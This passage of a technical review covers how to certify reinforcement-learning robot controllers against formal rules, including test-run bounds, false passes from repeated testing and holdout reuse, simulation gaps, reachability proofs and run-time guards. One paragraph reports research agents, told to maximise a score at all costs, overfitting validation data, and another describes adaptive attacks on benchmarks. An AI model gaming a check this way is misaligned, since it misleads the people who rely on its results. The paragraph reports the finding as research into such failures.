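It is less clear that anyone needed a formal check to find those changes. A designer who had read "stay below 90 km/h" before the first training run would probably have included a speeding penalty from the start. Sakano and colleagues think designers should have the formulas during training. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of checking a controller with the benefit of putting a known rule into its reward. An experimenter could separate the two by giving two groups of designers the same rules at the start and showing only one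 group the results of each check.

Compliance with the track rule rose from 8% to 99%, which is far too large a change to come from chance differences between drives, though luck in training could still have contributed. Compliance with the turning rule improved by 8 drives in 100, which chance alone could plausibly explain.

Extra training could well explain the robot's improvement. Performance on the goal rule improved by 36 points, more than on either of the rules the designers were targeting, although the reward for reaching the goal stayed the same. More training would produce this pattern. But smoother steering could also have shortened the robot's routes and brought it to the goal sooner, so the new reward may still have mattered.

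### What a round costs

The designer cannot start retraining until the regulator has run the traces through the evaluation software, and the regulator then has to wait for the new controller. Sakano and colleagues list this delay as a limitation and add that it is hard to predict how many rounds a controller will need. Their results don't help predict this because each controller went through only one redesign. A second redesign might further reduce the robot's sharp turns, or it might undo some of the progress on the other two rules.

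Evaluation time depends mainly on the length of the traces and the complexity of the formulas. It does not grow with the size of the network, which is the method's main practical advantage over proofs based on the network's weights. But the evaluation depends on the quality of the recordings. Sakano and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly when sensor readings are very uncertain, and that it is poorly suited to rules about events that rarely or never occur in the traces. They leave conflicts between rules to future work, which might involve ranking or weighting the rules.

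The group's next paper, *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026), takes up part of that problem but does not continue the loop. It proposes a navigation system that divides rules into hard constraints, which the robot must not break, and preferences, which only count against some routes. A conventional path planner chooses the route, so there is no learned controller to retrain, and the paper contains no experiments yet. The authors assume that someone has already translated the rules correctly, but their own example shows how easily this can go wrong. In their table of rules, the robot must leave a sidewalk within 5 seconds, but the text applies the same rule to grass, where the robot is supposed to prefer to be.

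## What a passing result shows and when to stop

Sakano and colleagues describe a loop that continues until the controller reaches a desired level of compliance. They don't set that level or say how many runs are needed to show that a controller has reached it. After one redesign, the kart broke the track rule in only 1 drive out of 100, but a controller that breaks the rule in one drive out of 21 on average could still produce that result by luck.

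### What clean runs establish

Suppose a controller violates a rule in a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. For 100 runs, that chance is 0.6% if p is 5%, but 37% if p is 1%. A hundred clean runs are therefore strong evidence against a violation rate of 5% and weak evidence against 1%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

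(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 runs with no failures and 5.8% after 50. The bound is 3.0% after 100 such runs, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995.

With each failure, a tester needs more runs to support the same claim. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculated how many runs a tester needs to show, with 90% confidence, that a controller fails at most 5% of the time. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation that also works when some runs fail.

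| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

If a controller only just meets the limit, it takes thousands of runs to show that it does, so improving the controller can take less effort than testing it more.

The worst run also gives a probabilistic bound on the others, even if it failed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) uses the lowest robustness among N runs as a cutoff. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all runs would do no worse than that cutoff. The retrained kart's worst speeding violation in 100 drives had a robustness of −10. With ε set to 3%, there is 95% confidence that at most 3% of drives would be worse than that.

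Average scores are much harder to bound. One controller that GS and colleagues tested earned an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed minimum for its true average was −278. The minimum is so low because the calculation uses only the range of possible rewards, apparently about 20,000 points here, and has to allow for rare runs that score at the bottom of that range. A bound on mean robustness would have the same weakness if robustness can vary widely.

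### What the bound assumes

The formula requires independent runs, and a tester can easily overcount them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robot tasks, robots do many jobs without a reset. Each job depends on how the earlier ones left the workspace, so a tester should count whole runs rather than individual jobs, or correct for the dependence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to claims about objects the robot has never seen. Support for such a claim depends on the number of objects tested, however often the robot handled each one.

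All of the kart's test drives were on one track. Suppose a tester instead ran 100 clean drives on each of 10 randomly chosen tracks. These drives would count as 10 clean cases rather than 1,000 when estimating the share of tracks that would cause trouble, so the upper bound on that share would be 26%. With a single track the bound is 95%, so the kart's drives provide almost no evidence about other tracks.

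The controller must also stay the same, so training after a successful check calls for another check. Krasowski and colleagues did this for a robot that has to dodge an obstacle in a prescribed direction. They first tested a conventional controller with small random changes added to its commands, and all 50 simulated runs were safe. They then used PPO to train a network that could alter the commands only within the tested range. A trained network doesn't choose its changes at random, so they ran another 50 tests on the result. These runs were also all safe, which supports a claim of at least 95% safe runs with 92.3% confidence.

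Finally, the test conditions must match the conditions in which the controller will be used. If a tester draws starting positions evenly from a map, the resulting bound applies to evenly drawn positions and can be wrong when most real journeys begin at the difficult end.

### How repeated testing weakens a pass

Suppose a team tests 20 redesigns, each with a true failure rate of 5%, for 50 runs each. Each redesign has a 0.95^50, or 7.7%, chance of passing every run, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^20, or about 80%. If the team reports only that one, its 50 clean runs will look like much stronger evidence than they are.

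*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false passes in iterative design loops. The first is choosing the best of several candidates, which favours those that scored well by luck. The second is testing over many rounds, which creates more opportunities for a design to pass by chance. Both happen even when every test uses fresh runs. The third is reusing test cases, because later designs adapt to those cases.

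Extending a test until it passes is a less obvious form of repetition. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but their 90% guarantee no longer holds if the tester applies their table at each step. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of no failures in 45 runs. If it fails once, the tester continues to 77 runs, then to 105 and 132, and accepts it as soon as the number of failures is within the table's limit. Over these four checks, the chance of a false pass rises from 10% to about 20%.

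Sequential tests allow early stopping by setting stricter limits for early checks of the results. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needed up to 32% fewer trials than its alternatives. Continuous scores can save more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference between controllers that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. Robustness could serve as that score, except for the kart's track rule, where it takes only two values.

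### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ignore the results from the design rounds and check the final controller on new runs. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the tester to freeze each candidate before collecting a fresh sample. If 59 new runs produce no violations, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%, however many designs came before. These runs take little time in an emulator but may take days on a real robot.

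The 5% error allowance covers only one final check. If the controller fails and the designers return with another, the new check gives them a second chance to pass by luck. A team that plans at most 20 final checks can divide the allowance equally among them, giving each 0.25%. Each check then needs 117 clean runs instead of 59. A team that doesn't know how many checks it will need can give check number r an allowance of 5% / (r(r + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 5%.

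| Final check | Error allowance | Clean runs needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 72 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 94 |
| 5th | 0.17% | 125 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 151 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 177 |

The required number of runs grows slowly, but good controllers fail the check more often. A controller with a true violation rate of 1% has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a violation, but only a 17% chance of completing 177. For later checks, it is better to plan more runs and allow a few violations.

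Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a controller passes. GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine noise settings and divided their error allowance by nine. In a simulated car task, the best controller failed 4.60% of 10,000 noise-free runs. The corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, just over the 5% limit, so it did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%, which is within the limit.

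A sequence of tests needs no correction if its order is fixed beforehand and testing stops at the first failure. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses this rule and certifies the last setting that passed. Krasowski and colleagues followed the same pattern when they widened the range of command changes step by step until a check failed. A design loop needs the correction because it continues after failures and stops at the first pass.

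### Reusing the same test cases

Fresh runs are not always available, since a regulator may own only a limited set of recorded traffic scenes. Reusing a saved list of starting points also makes comparisons between controllers fairer. But designs can become fitted to the reused scenes or starting points even if the designers never see them, because every report reveals something about them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the reused test set.

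Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. For each question, a program compares the training-set and test-set answers. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns only the training answer. Otherwise, it returns the test answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the same experiment, the method prevented the false gain.

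Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument that applies to design loops. If the feedback so far could have taken M different forms, it could have led the designers to at most M different designs. The chance of a false pass is then at most M times the chance for a single design chosen in advance. Suppose a regulator reuses one hidden list of scenarios for up to five rounds, allows a 5% total chance of a false pass, requires the controller to pass every scenario, and ends the loop at the first pass.

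| Feedback after each failed round | Possible histories before round 5 | Scenarios needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" and nothing else | 1 | 90 |
| Pass or fail for each of three rules | 2,401 | 242 |
| Satisfaction rate for each rule, in whole per cent | about 10^24 | about 1,170 |

If the designers hear only "failed", there is just one possible history, so reuse requires no more than the ordinary correction for five tests. With detailed reports like those in the Maryland loop, the list would have to be 13 times as long to give the same guarantee.

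Sun and colleagues built a similar rule into a program that improves classifiers automatically. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and its only feedback was which change, if any, the program accepted. In other versions of the loop, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. With the restricted feedback and a matching error allowance, there were no such false acceptances, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

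The danger grows with the number of separate scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the required test set size grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language model benchmarks with deliberately chosen submissions. An attacker shown only new records in the overall score ended up with a false winner in 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

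Reusing a check often does less harm when designers are trying to build a good controller than when an attacker is trying to exploit the check. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based research agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, validation scores were more than 10% better than scores on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

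The regulator needs two lists, because a designer who is told only that a controller failed cannot diagnose the failure. Designers can use the development list as often as they like and see every trace from it, but they see only the verdict from a separate hidden list.

The regulator can hold back specifications in the same way. For the requirement "stay on the track", the designers might receive the formula with the 60-step recovery window, while the regulator also checks that the kart spends less than 5% of the race on the grass. A kart that exploits the window would fail the hidden formula. But the hidden formula has to follow from the written requirement, or the designers will fail a rule that nobody gave them. Once the designers learn why they failed, the regulator needs a new hidden formula.

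### Rare failures

The 3/N rule requires many scenarios when failures are rare, particularly if the requirement being tested seldom applies. In the ship experiments, the collision rules applied in 21% of the random scenarios for ships trained on random traffic. Showing that such a ship breaks the rules in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and so about 14,300 scenarios.

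Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the most serious failures are rare enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner systems accepts a catastrophic failure only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1 of every 1,000 flights, and a drone crashes in 10% of gusty flights and never in calm air. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary test flights would probably include no crash. A tester could instead simulate 500 gusty flights and 500 calm ones. About 50 of the gusty flights would crash, a rate of 10%. Multiplying that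 rate by the real frequency of gusts gives the true crash rate of 1 in 10,000.

That is a good estimate but a poor upper bound. The 500 crash-free flights in calm air are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.6% in those conditions, and nearly all real flights take place in calm air. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the tester has identified every important cause of crashes and knows how often each occurs. Searching for violations can help find these causes.

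### The gap between simulation and use

A bound from simulated runs applies to the simulator. GS and colleagues measured how quickly it can stop applying by adding noise to a simulated robot's observations and commands. The robot had to reach a goal without exceeding a limit on safety violations. These are the results for the best of their four controllers, with 10,000 runs per setting and noise scaled to the range of each signal:

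| Noise | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| 10% on commands | 3.0% |
| 5% on observations | 38.9% |
| 10% on observations | 67.4% |

The controller tolerates inaccurate motors but not inaccurate sensors, which a test without noise could not have shown. The failure rate also depends on the type of noise. Ordinary random noise of 0.05 raised it to 38.9%, but a bounded "adversarial" disturbance of 0.06 on the observations left it at 2.9%. A likely explanation is that the group didn't scale the adversarial disturbance to each sensor's range. A tester should therefore measure the noise of the real sensors before choosing the levels to simulate.

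GS and colleagues use such tables to map the conditions in which a controller stays within its failure limit, which they call its operational design domain. They propose this map as evidence for buyers and regulators who can't inspect the controller's internals. Their certificate combines a definition of failure, a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and the map. Failure includes not completing the task, since a controller can avoid violations by giving up early. All their tests were simulated, so someone would still have to show that the real conditions fall within the map.

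Simulated and real runs should be counted separately. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a certification procedure can lose its guarantee if it treats simulated results as equivalent to real ones. Suppose a controller completes 10,000 simulated drives and 20 real ones without a failure. Counting them together gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, while the real drives alone give 13.9%. If the simulator omits the cause of the real failures, only the second figure is valid. Designers can still use simulation freely to decide which controller to test and where, as long as they calculate the final bound from real runs.

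### Why the loop may never succeed

More rounds do not guarantee a passing controller. In an invented example, a kart has to stay below 90 km/h and finish its lap within a time limit, each in at least 95% of drives. With a small speeding penalty, it meets the speed rule in 70% of drives and the time rule in 98%. With a large penalty, the rates are 97% and 75%. A designer who always changes the penalty to fix the rule with the lower rate will switch between these two versions indefinitely. A medium penalty might give 88% and 90%, which fails both rules.

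A trade-off between rewards doesn't always produce this conflict. The third kart rule in SAFE-SMART is a lap limit of 1,100 steps, rather than ROVER's turning rule. Although the redesign reduced the reward for fast laps, the share of drives within the limit rose from 86% to 100%.

When a conflict persists, designers need to know whether the rules or the controller causes it. One recorded drive that satisfies every rule, perhaps by a human driver, proves that the rules can all be met from that starting point. The controller may then need more training, a larger network or better observations, such as a record of how long the kart has been off the track. If nobody can produce such a drive, the regulators should review the rules before another training round.

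### When to stop

A team should set its limits before the first round. For the controller that did best in the noise tests, training aimed to keep the average safety cost per run at 25, but GS and colleagues let each test run cost up to 100. Under the adversarial disturbances, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3.3%, well within the 5% limit. With a cost limit of 25 per run, the bound would have averaged 47.5%, so a regulator who chose the cost limit after seeing these results could justify either passing or failing the controller.

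The loop then becomes:

```
fix the limit for each rule, the maximum number of rounds,
    the number of final checks and the total error allowance

for each round:
    train, then test on the development scenarios
    if the results are comfortably within the limits:
        freeze the controller
        run the next final check on fresh or hidden scenarios
        if it passes: stop and accept the controller
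        if no final checks remain: stop without a controller
    if several rounds bring no clear improvement:
        review the rules, the observations and the type of controller

stop without a controller
```

"Comfortably" matters because final checks are scarce and a borderline controller will probably waste one. "Clear improvement" requires enough runs to detect it. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per controller. With 100 runs per round, a team could easily mistake slow progress for none.

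A final check can end early if the controller has already failed. With 100 runs, a 5% violation limit and 95% confidence, the check allows one violation. The tester can stop at the second violation, because rejecting a controller early never causes a bad one to be accepted.

The procedure has to be able to end without certifying a controller. *StreamLTT* (2026), a method for certifying controllers when consecutive test cases depend on one another, returns "no certified policy" if no candidate passes. A team can then keep its existing controller or limit the new one to conditions where it did well. The second option uses the test results to choose those conditions, so the restricted controller needs its own final check.

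## Adding proofs or run-time guards to the loop

Even if a controller passes carefully planned final checks, it may violate a requirement in later runs. A proof can rule out such violations because it uses the environment's equations, and often the network's weights, which recorded runs don't contain. A run-time guard instead corrects the controller's actions during use, which makes some violations impossible or rare whatever the network outputs.

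### Proving what a network can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from those initial states can fail within the steps computed. The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so programs compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If one of these larger sets contains an unsafe state, the system may or may not be able to reach it.

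*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that bounds the network and the environment's motion together. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits a range of states or the input range of one neuron and bounds the two parts separately.

CLIPPER describes each set as a box aligned with the axes, which works badly when a vehicle turns. Suppose a kart's possible positions fill a strip 2 metres long and 0.2 metres wide. The smallest box around the strip covers 0.4 square metres if the strip lies along an axis, but 2.4 if it lies at 45 degrees, and the extra space can carry over into later steps.

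Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural network controllers. The specification holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved six of those, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes for each. It failed on a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, as did every other program in the comparison. No problem ran for more than 50 steps, and the proofs apply to discrete-time versions of the systems, so they don't strictly cover the continuous motion.

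Network size also limits what can be verified. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. It instead lets the large planner propose a route and verifies only a small controller that keeps the vehicle close to that route. Akinwande and colleagues write that even the best current programs cannot handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

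The network that Schulman and colleagues used for their robot tasks has only 128 hidden neurons, so its size alone would not prevent a proof. The kart is hard to prove anything about because a game emulator supplies no equations. The TurtleBot's motion is easy to describe, but its network receives 24 laser measurements, so a proof would also need a model of what the laser measures from every position in the room.

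### Retraining until the proof succeeds

A designer can make a proof easier by preparing for it during training. Trainify, a program from 2022, divides the range of states into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so every state in a box leads to the same action. Trainify computes the network's action for each box, uses the environment's equations to find which boxes could come next, and checks the resulting finite map against the specification. If the check fails, it splits the boxes where the failure occurred and continues training.

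Suppose a kart must stay below 90 km/h and gains or loses 5 km/h at each step. The initial boxes are 0–30, 30–60 and 60–90. One step of abstraction and refinement could go like this:

1. After training, the network accelerates in all three boxes.
2. From the 60–90 box, the next speed lies between 65 and 95, so the map contains a violation. The check returns this box as the counterexample.
3. Trainify splits it into 60–75 and 75–90.
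4. After more training, the network accelerates in the 60–75 box and brakes in the 75–90 box. The next speeds are 65–80 and 70–85. No box now leads to 90, so the rule holds for a run of any length.

Without the split, the only safe action in the 60–90 box would be to brake, and the kart could never go much faster than 60.

The map can also contain steps that the real system never takes, because a box may include states that no run reaches. Trainify splits such boxes anyway, which adds rounds. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, instead check whether a counterexample is real, including whether the network would make the decisions that the counterexample requires.

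On six simulated control tasks, Trainify's controllers satisfied all their specifications and earned about as much reward as conventionally trained ones. For the conventional controllers, the reachability program Verisig 2.0 verified only 8 of 16 cases. In some of the other cases the controller violated the specification, and in others Verisig did not support that type of specification.

The number of boxes limits this approach to systems with few variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 boxes, while the TurtleBot's 26 inputs would give 10^26. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a later training loop that analyses the network itself. The loop needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, though it took longer than ordinary training.

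Another way to cover runs of any length is to train a certificate alongside the controller. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V is below 1 in every starting state, above 1 in every unsafe state, and falls at every step of every run, then no run can reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. Each condition concerns at most one step, so a program can check it without following whole runs.

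*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) puts this into a loop. After each round of training, the network verifier Marabou searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. The program adds several points near that state to the training data, so that the networks learn to behave well throughout the area around it, and retrains both. The loop ends with a proof when Marabou finds no counterexample, but this may never happen. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks a related kind of certificate on much larger networks than earlier logic-based solvers could handle.

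### One proof for many controllers

With these methods, each new version of a network needs a new proof. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, proposes proving a rule about actions instead, so that the proof covers any controller that follows the rule. Mitsch also argues that errors accumulate in reachability analysis and limit its guarantees to seconds at most, which is too short for a flight of several hours.

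A control envelope is a rule that states which actions are allowed in which situations. For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and its controller chooses an action every half second. Accelerating for half a second moves the car 10.25 metres forward and raises its speed to 21 metres per second, and it then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The envelope therefore allows acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away.

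The proof is short. If the car can stop in time now, it still can after braking, and the envelope allows acceleration only if the car will still be able to stop in time half a second later. The car can therefore always stop in time. Real systems need a theorem prover for this step, and Mitsch uses KeYmaera X.

A designer can use the same envelope in several ways:

- **As a monitor.** At 50 metres, the monitor rejects acceleration and brakes instead, which takes 40 metres.
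- **As a reward term.** Proposing to accelerate at 50 metres has a safety margin of 50 − 54.35, or −4.35. The controller can learn from this penalty without having to crash.
- **As a target for network verification.** A verifier checks that the network never proposes a forbidden action. It analyses the network alone, which is possible for much larger networks than analysing whole runs.

The monitor needs only the network's proposed action, so the controller can remain a black box, whereas verifying the network requires its weights. A controller performs badly when a monitor constantly overrides its actions, and the reward term addresses this problem.

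The main drawback is that someone has to model how the environment behaves, and the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the envelope is no longer safe. Mitsch's monitors also compare the environment with the model, but they may not detect the wet road until the car brakes.

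A controller can also stay within a safety envelope without being useful, as a car that never moves would. Mitsch suggests proving separately that the system can reach its goal and rewarding the controller for making faster progress than the proof requires. The paper sketches this framework but does not test it, so it does not show how much the combination would improve a controller.

### Guards for rules with deadlines

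A monitor for "never collide" only has to prevent bad actions, but a rule with a deadline may require the guard to steer. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules throughout training, when an uncontrolled robot might run out of battery. In one of their simulations, a robot earns reward by monitoring a region but has to visit one of two moving chargers at least every 90 steps:

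always[0,210] eventually[0,90] (at charger 1 or at charger 2)

The guard computes how much time the robot has to spare. For a single charger, this is

b = τ − (distance + charger's top speed · τ) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance)

where τ is the number of steps left. It assumes that the charger moves away at full speed and that the disturbance always pushes against the robot.

Suppose the robot's top speed is 1.2 metres per step, the largest disturbance is 0.2, and the charger's top speed is 0.3. With the charger 40 metres away and 90 steps left, b = 90 − (40 + 27) = 23. If the robot is still 40 metres away when 60 steps are left, b = 60 − (40 + 18) = 2.

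At each step, the guard makes the smallest change to the network's action that keeps b from falling by more than γ · b, where γ is a chosen constant. With γ = 0.1, b may fall by 2.3 per step when it is 23, so the robot can drive away from the charger. When b is 2, it may fall by only 0.2. Waiting would lower it by 0.7, so the guard makes the robot approach a stationary charger at 0.5 metres per step or faster.

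The robot satisfied the charging rule in 99.56% of training episodes. It satisfied a harder rule, with two randomly moving targets and a charger, in 95.2%. In both cases, the robot earned less reward than it did without the guard, because it had to leave the region where it earned points.

Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes the required correction impossible, the guard allows an extra fall of ε, and a theorem shows that the delay is at most ε/γ. But the guard sets ε during the run, so the theorem does not give a maximum delay in advance.

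The method needs no access to the network and works with any of the usual training algorithms. It requires the speed limits and the largest disturbance as inputs, and it assumes that the robot can move in any direction immediately, whereas a kart or a TurtleBot has to turn first. The guard also has to stay in place after training. The network receives the robot's state but no countdown, so it has no direct information about how close a deadline is.

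### Guards based on measured prediction errors

Without reliable limits like these, a guard can estimate its errors from data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) does this for a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. A PPO controller sets the throttle, and the specification requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

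The guard predicts the next airspeed with a simple linear formula. To measure the formula's error, the researchers compared its predictions with recorded speeds they had not used to fit it. They then found the margin that 70% of the errors fell within. If that margin were 1.2 feet per second, the guard would treat each prediction as a range of plus or minus 1.2 feet per second. This technique, called conformal prediction, works without assuming any particular distribution of errors.

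During a run, the guard predicts six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead. For each throttle setting the aircraft can reach in one step, it computes the lowest robustness within the predicted range. If any settings keep this value positive, it applies the one among them that restricts the controller least. Otherwise it applies the setting with the highest value.

Beirami and Islam compared this guard with the unguarded controller and with a simpler guard that only limits how fast the throttle changes. They ran each version 20 times at four levels of difficulty. The hardest level combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change of target.

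| Conditions | Allowed error | PPO alone | Throttle limiter | Conformal guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the conformal guard succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for PPO alone, which is probably a real improvement. The throttle limiter succeeded in 15, and the difference between it and the conformal guard could easily be chance. The conformal guard's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

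The 95% is a measured success rate, although the paper calls the result a strong probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee applies to prediction errors, at a level of 70% for a single step. It assumes conditions similar to those in which the researchers measured the errors, all without stress. They mention widening the range to allow for moderate changes. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* adds that feedback control alone often breaks this assumption. Here, the guard changes the throttle and so leads the aircraft into states that the unguarded controller may rarely have visited.

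The guard also slows the aircraft's response. After the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with PPO alone, 4.7 with the limiter and 6.3 with the conformal guard. The computing time was negligible, but this system has only two state variables and one action.

### Testing a safe controller before improving it

Krasowski and colleagues let the network alter a safe controller's commands only within a range that has already passed a test with random changes, which avoids the need for corrections during use. Their method requires a simulator and an initial safe controller, but not knowledge of the simulator's equations or the controller's design.

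The guarantee is statistical, like that of any final check. Testing first helps because training then begins from behaviour that has already passed, so designers can focus the reward on performance.

The trained network still needs its own test, because its changes may not cancel out as random ones largely do. The permitted change in turning rate was 0.01 radians per second. Over a full run of about 10 seconds, a network that always changed the rate in the same direction could turn the robot by 5.7 degrees if the safe controller did not correct for it. Random changes would typically add up to about 0.2 degrees. The trained network mostly chose actions near the edge of its range.

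A narrow range also leaves little room for improvement. Over 200 runs, the average score, which combines safety with progress towards the goal, rose from 0.76 to 0.78. That difference could be chance, although the network also made more progress than the safe controller as measured by the training reward. A wider range would allow larger gains but failed the test with random changes.

### Access to the network and the environment

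A regulator who cannot see a company's network can use only some of these methods.

| Method | Network stays a black box? | What it needs to know about the environment | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability (CLIPPER) | No | Equations | No violation within a fixed number of steps |
| Trainify | Yes, but it must be trained on boxes | Equations | The specification holds for runs of any length |
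| Trained certificate | No | Equations | No violation in runs of any length |
| Envelope with monitor | Yes | Equations and physical limits | No violation while the model is correct |
| Guard for deadlines | Yes | Simple motion and speed limits | Delay limited by the correction it could not make |
| Conformal guard | Yes | Recordings from similar conditions | A stated error rate for predictions |
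| Krasowski's method | Yes | A simulator and a safe controller | A minimum success rate, with stated confidence |

Copying the network's behaviour into a simpler model does not remove the need for access to the network. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) recorded a network's actions and trained decision trees to imitate them. Using the trees, a standard solver found thousands of runs of interest within minutes, although it could not handle even very small problems with the network itself. But because the trees only approximate the network, each run has to be replayed on the network, and finding no violation in the trees does not prove that the network has none.

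A speed guard is probably the most practical addition for the Maryland kart, since the retrained controller still broke the limit in 17 of 100 drives. The guard could release the accelerator at 85 km/h without access to the network. Someone would have to measure how much speed the kart can gain after that, for example on a downhill stretch or from a boost. A guard for the track rule would be harder to build because it would have to steer.

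The regulator should then test the kart's controller and guard together, because the guard changes where the kart goes and could make it break another rule. The report should also count how often the guard acts, because a controller that passes every drive but needs correction at every corner still needs fixing in the next round.
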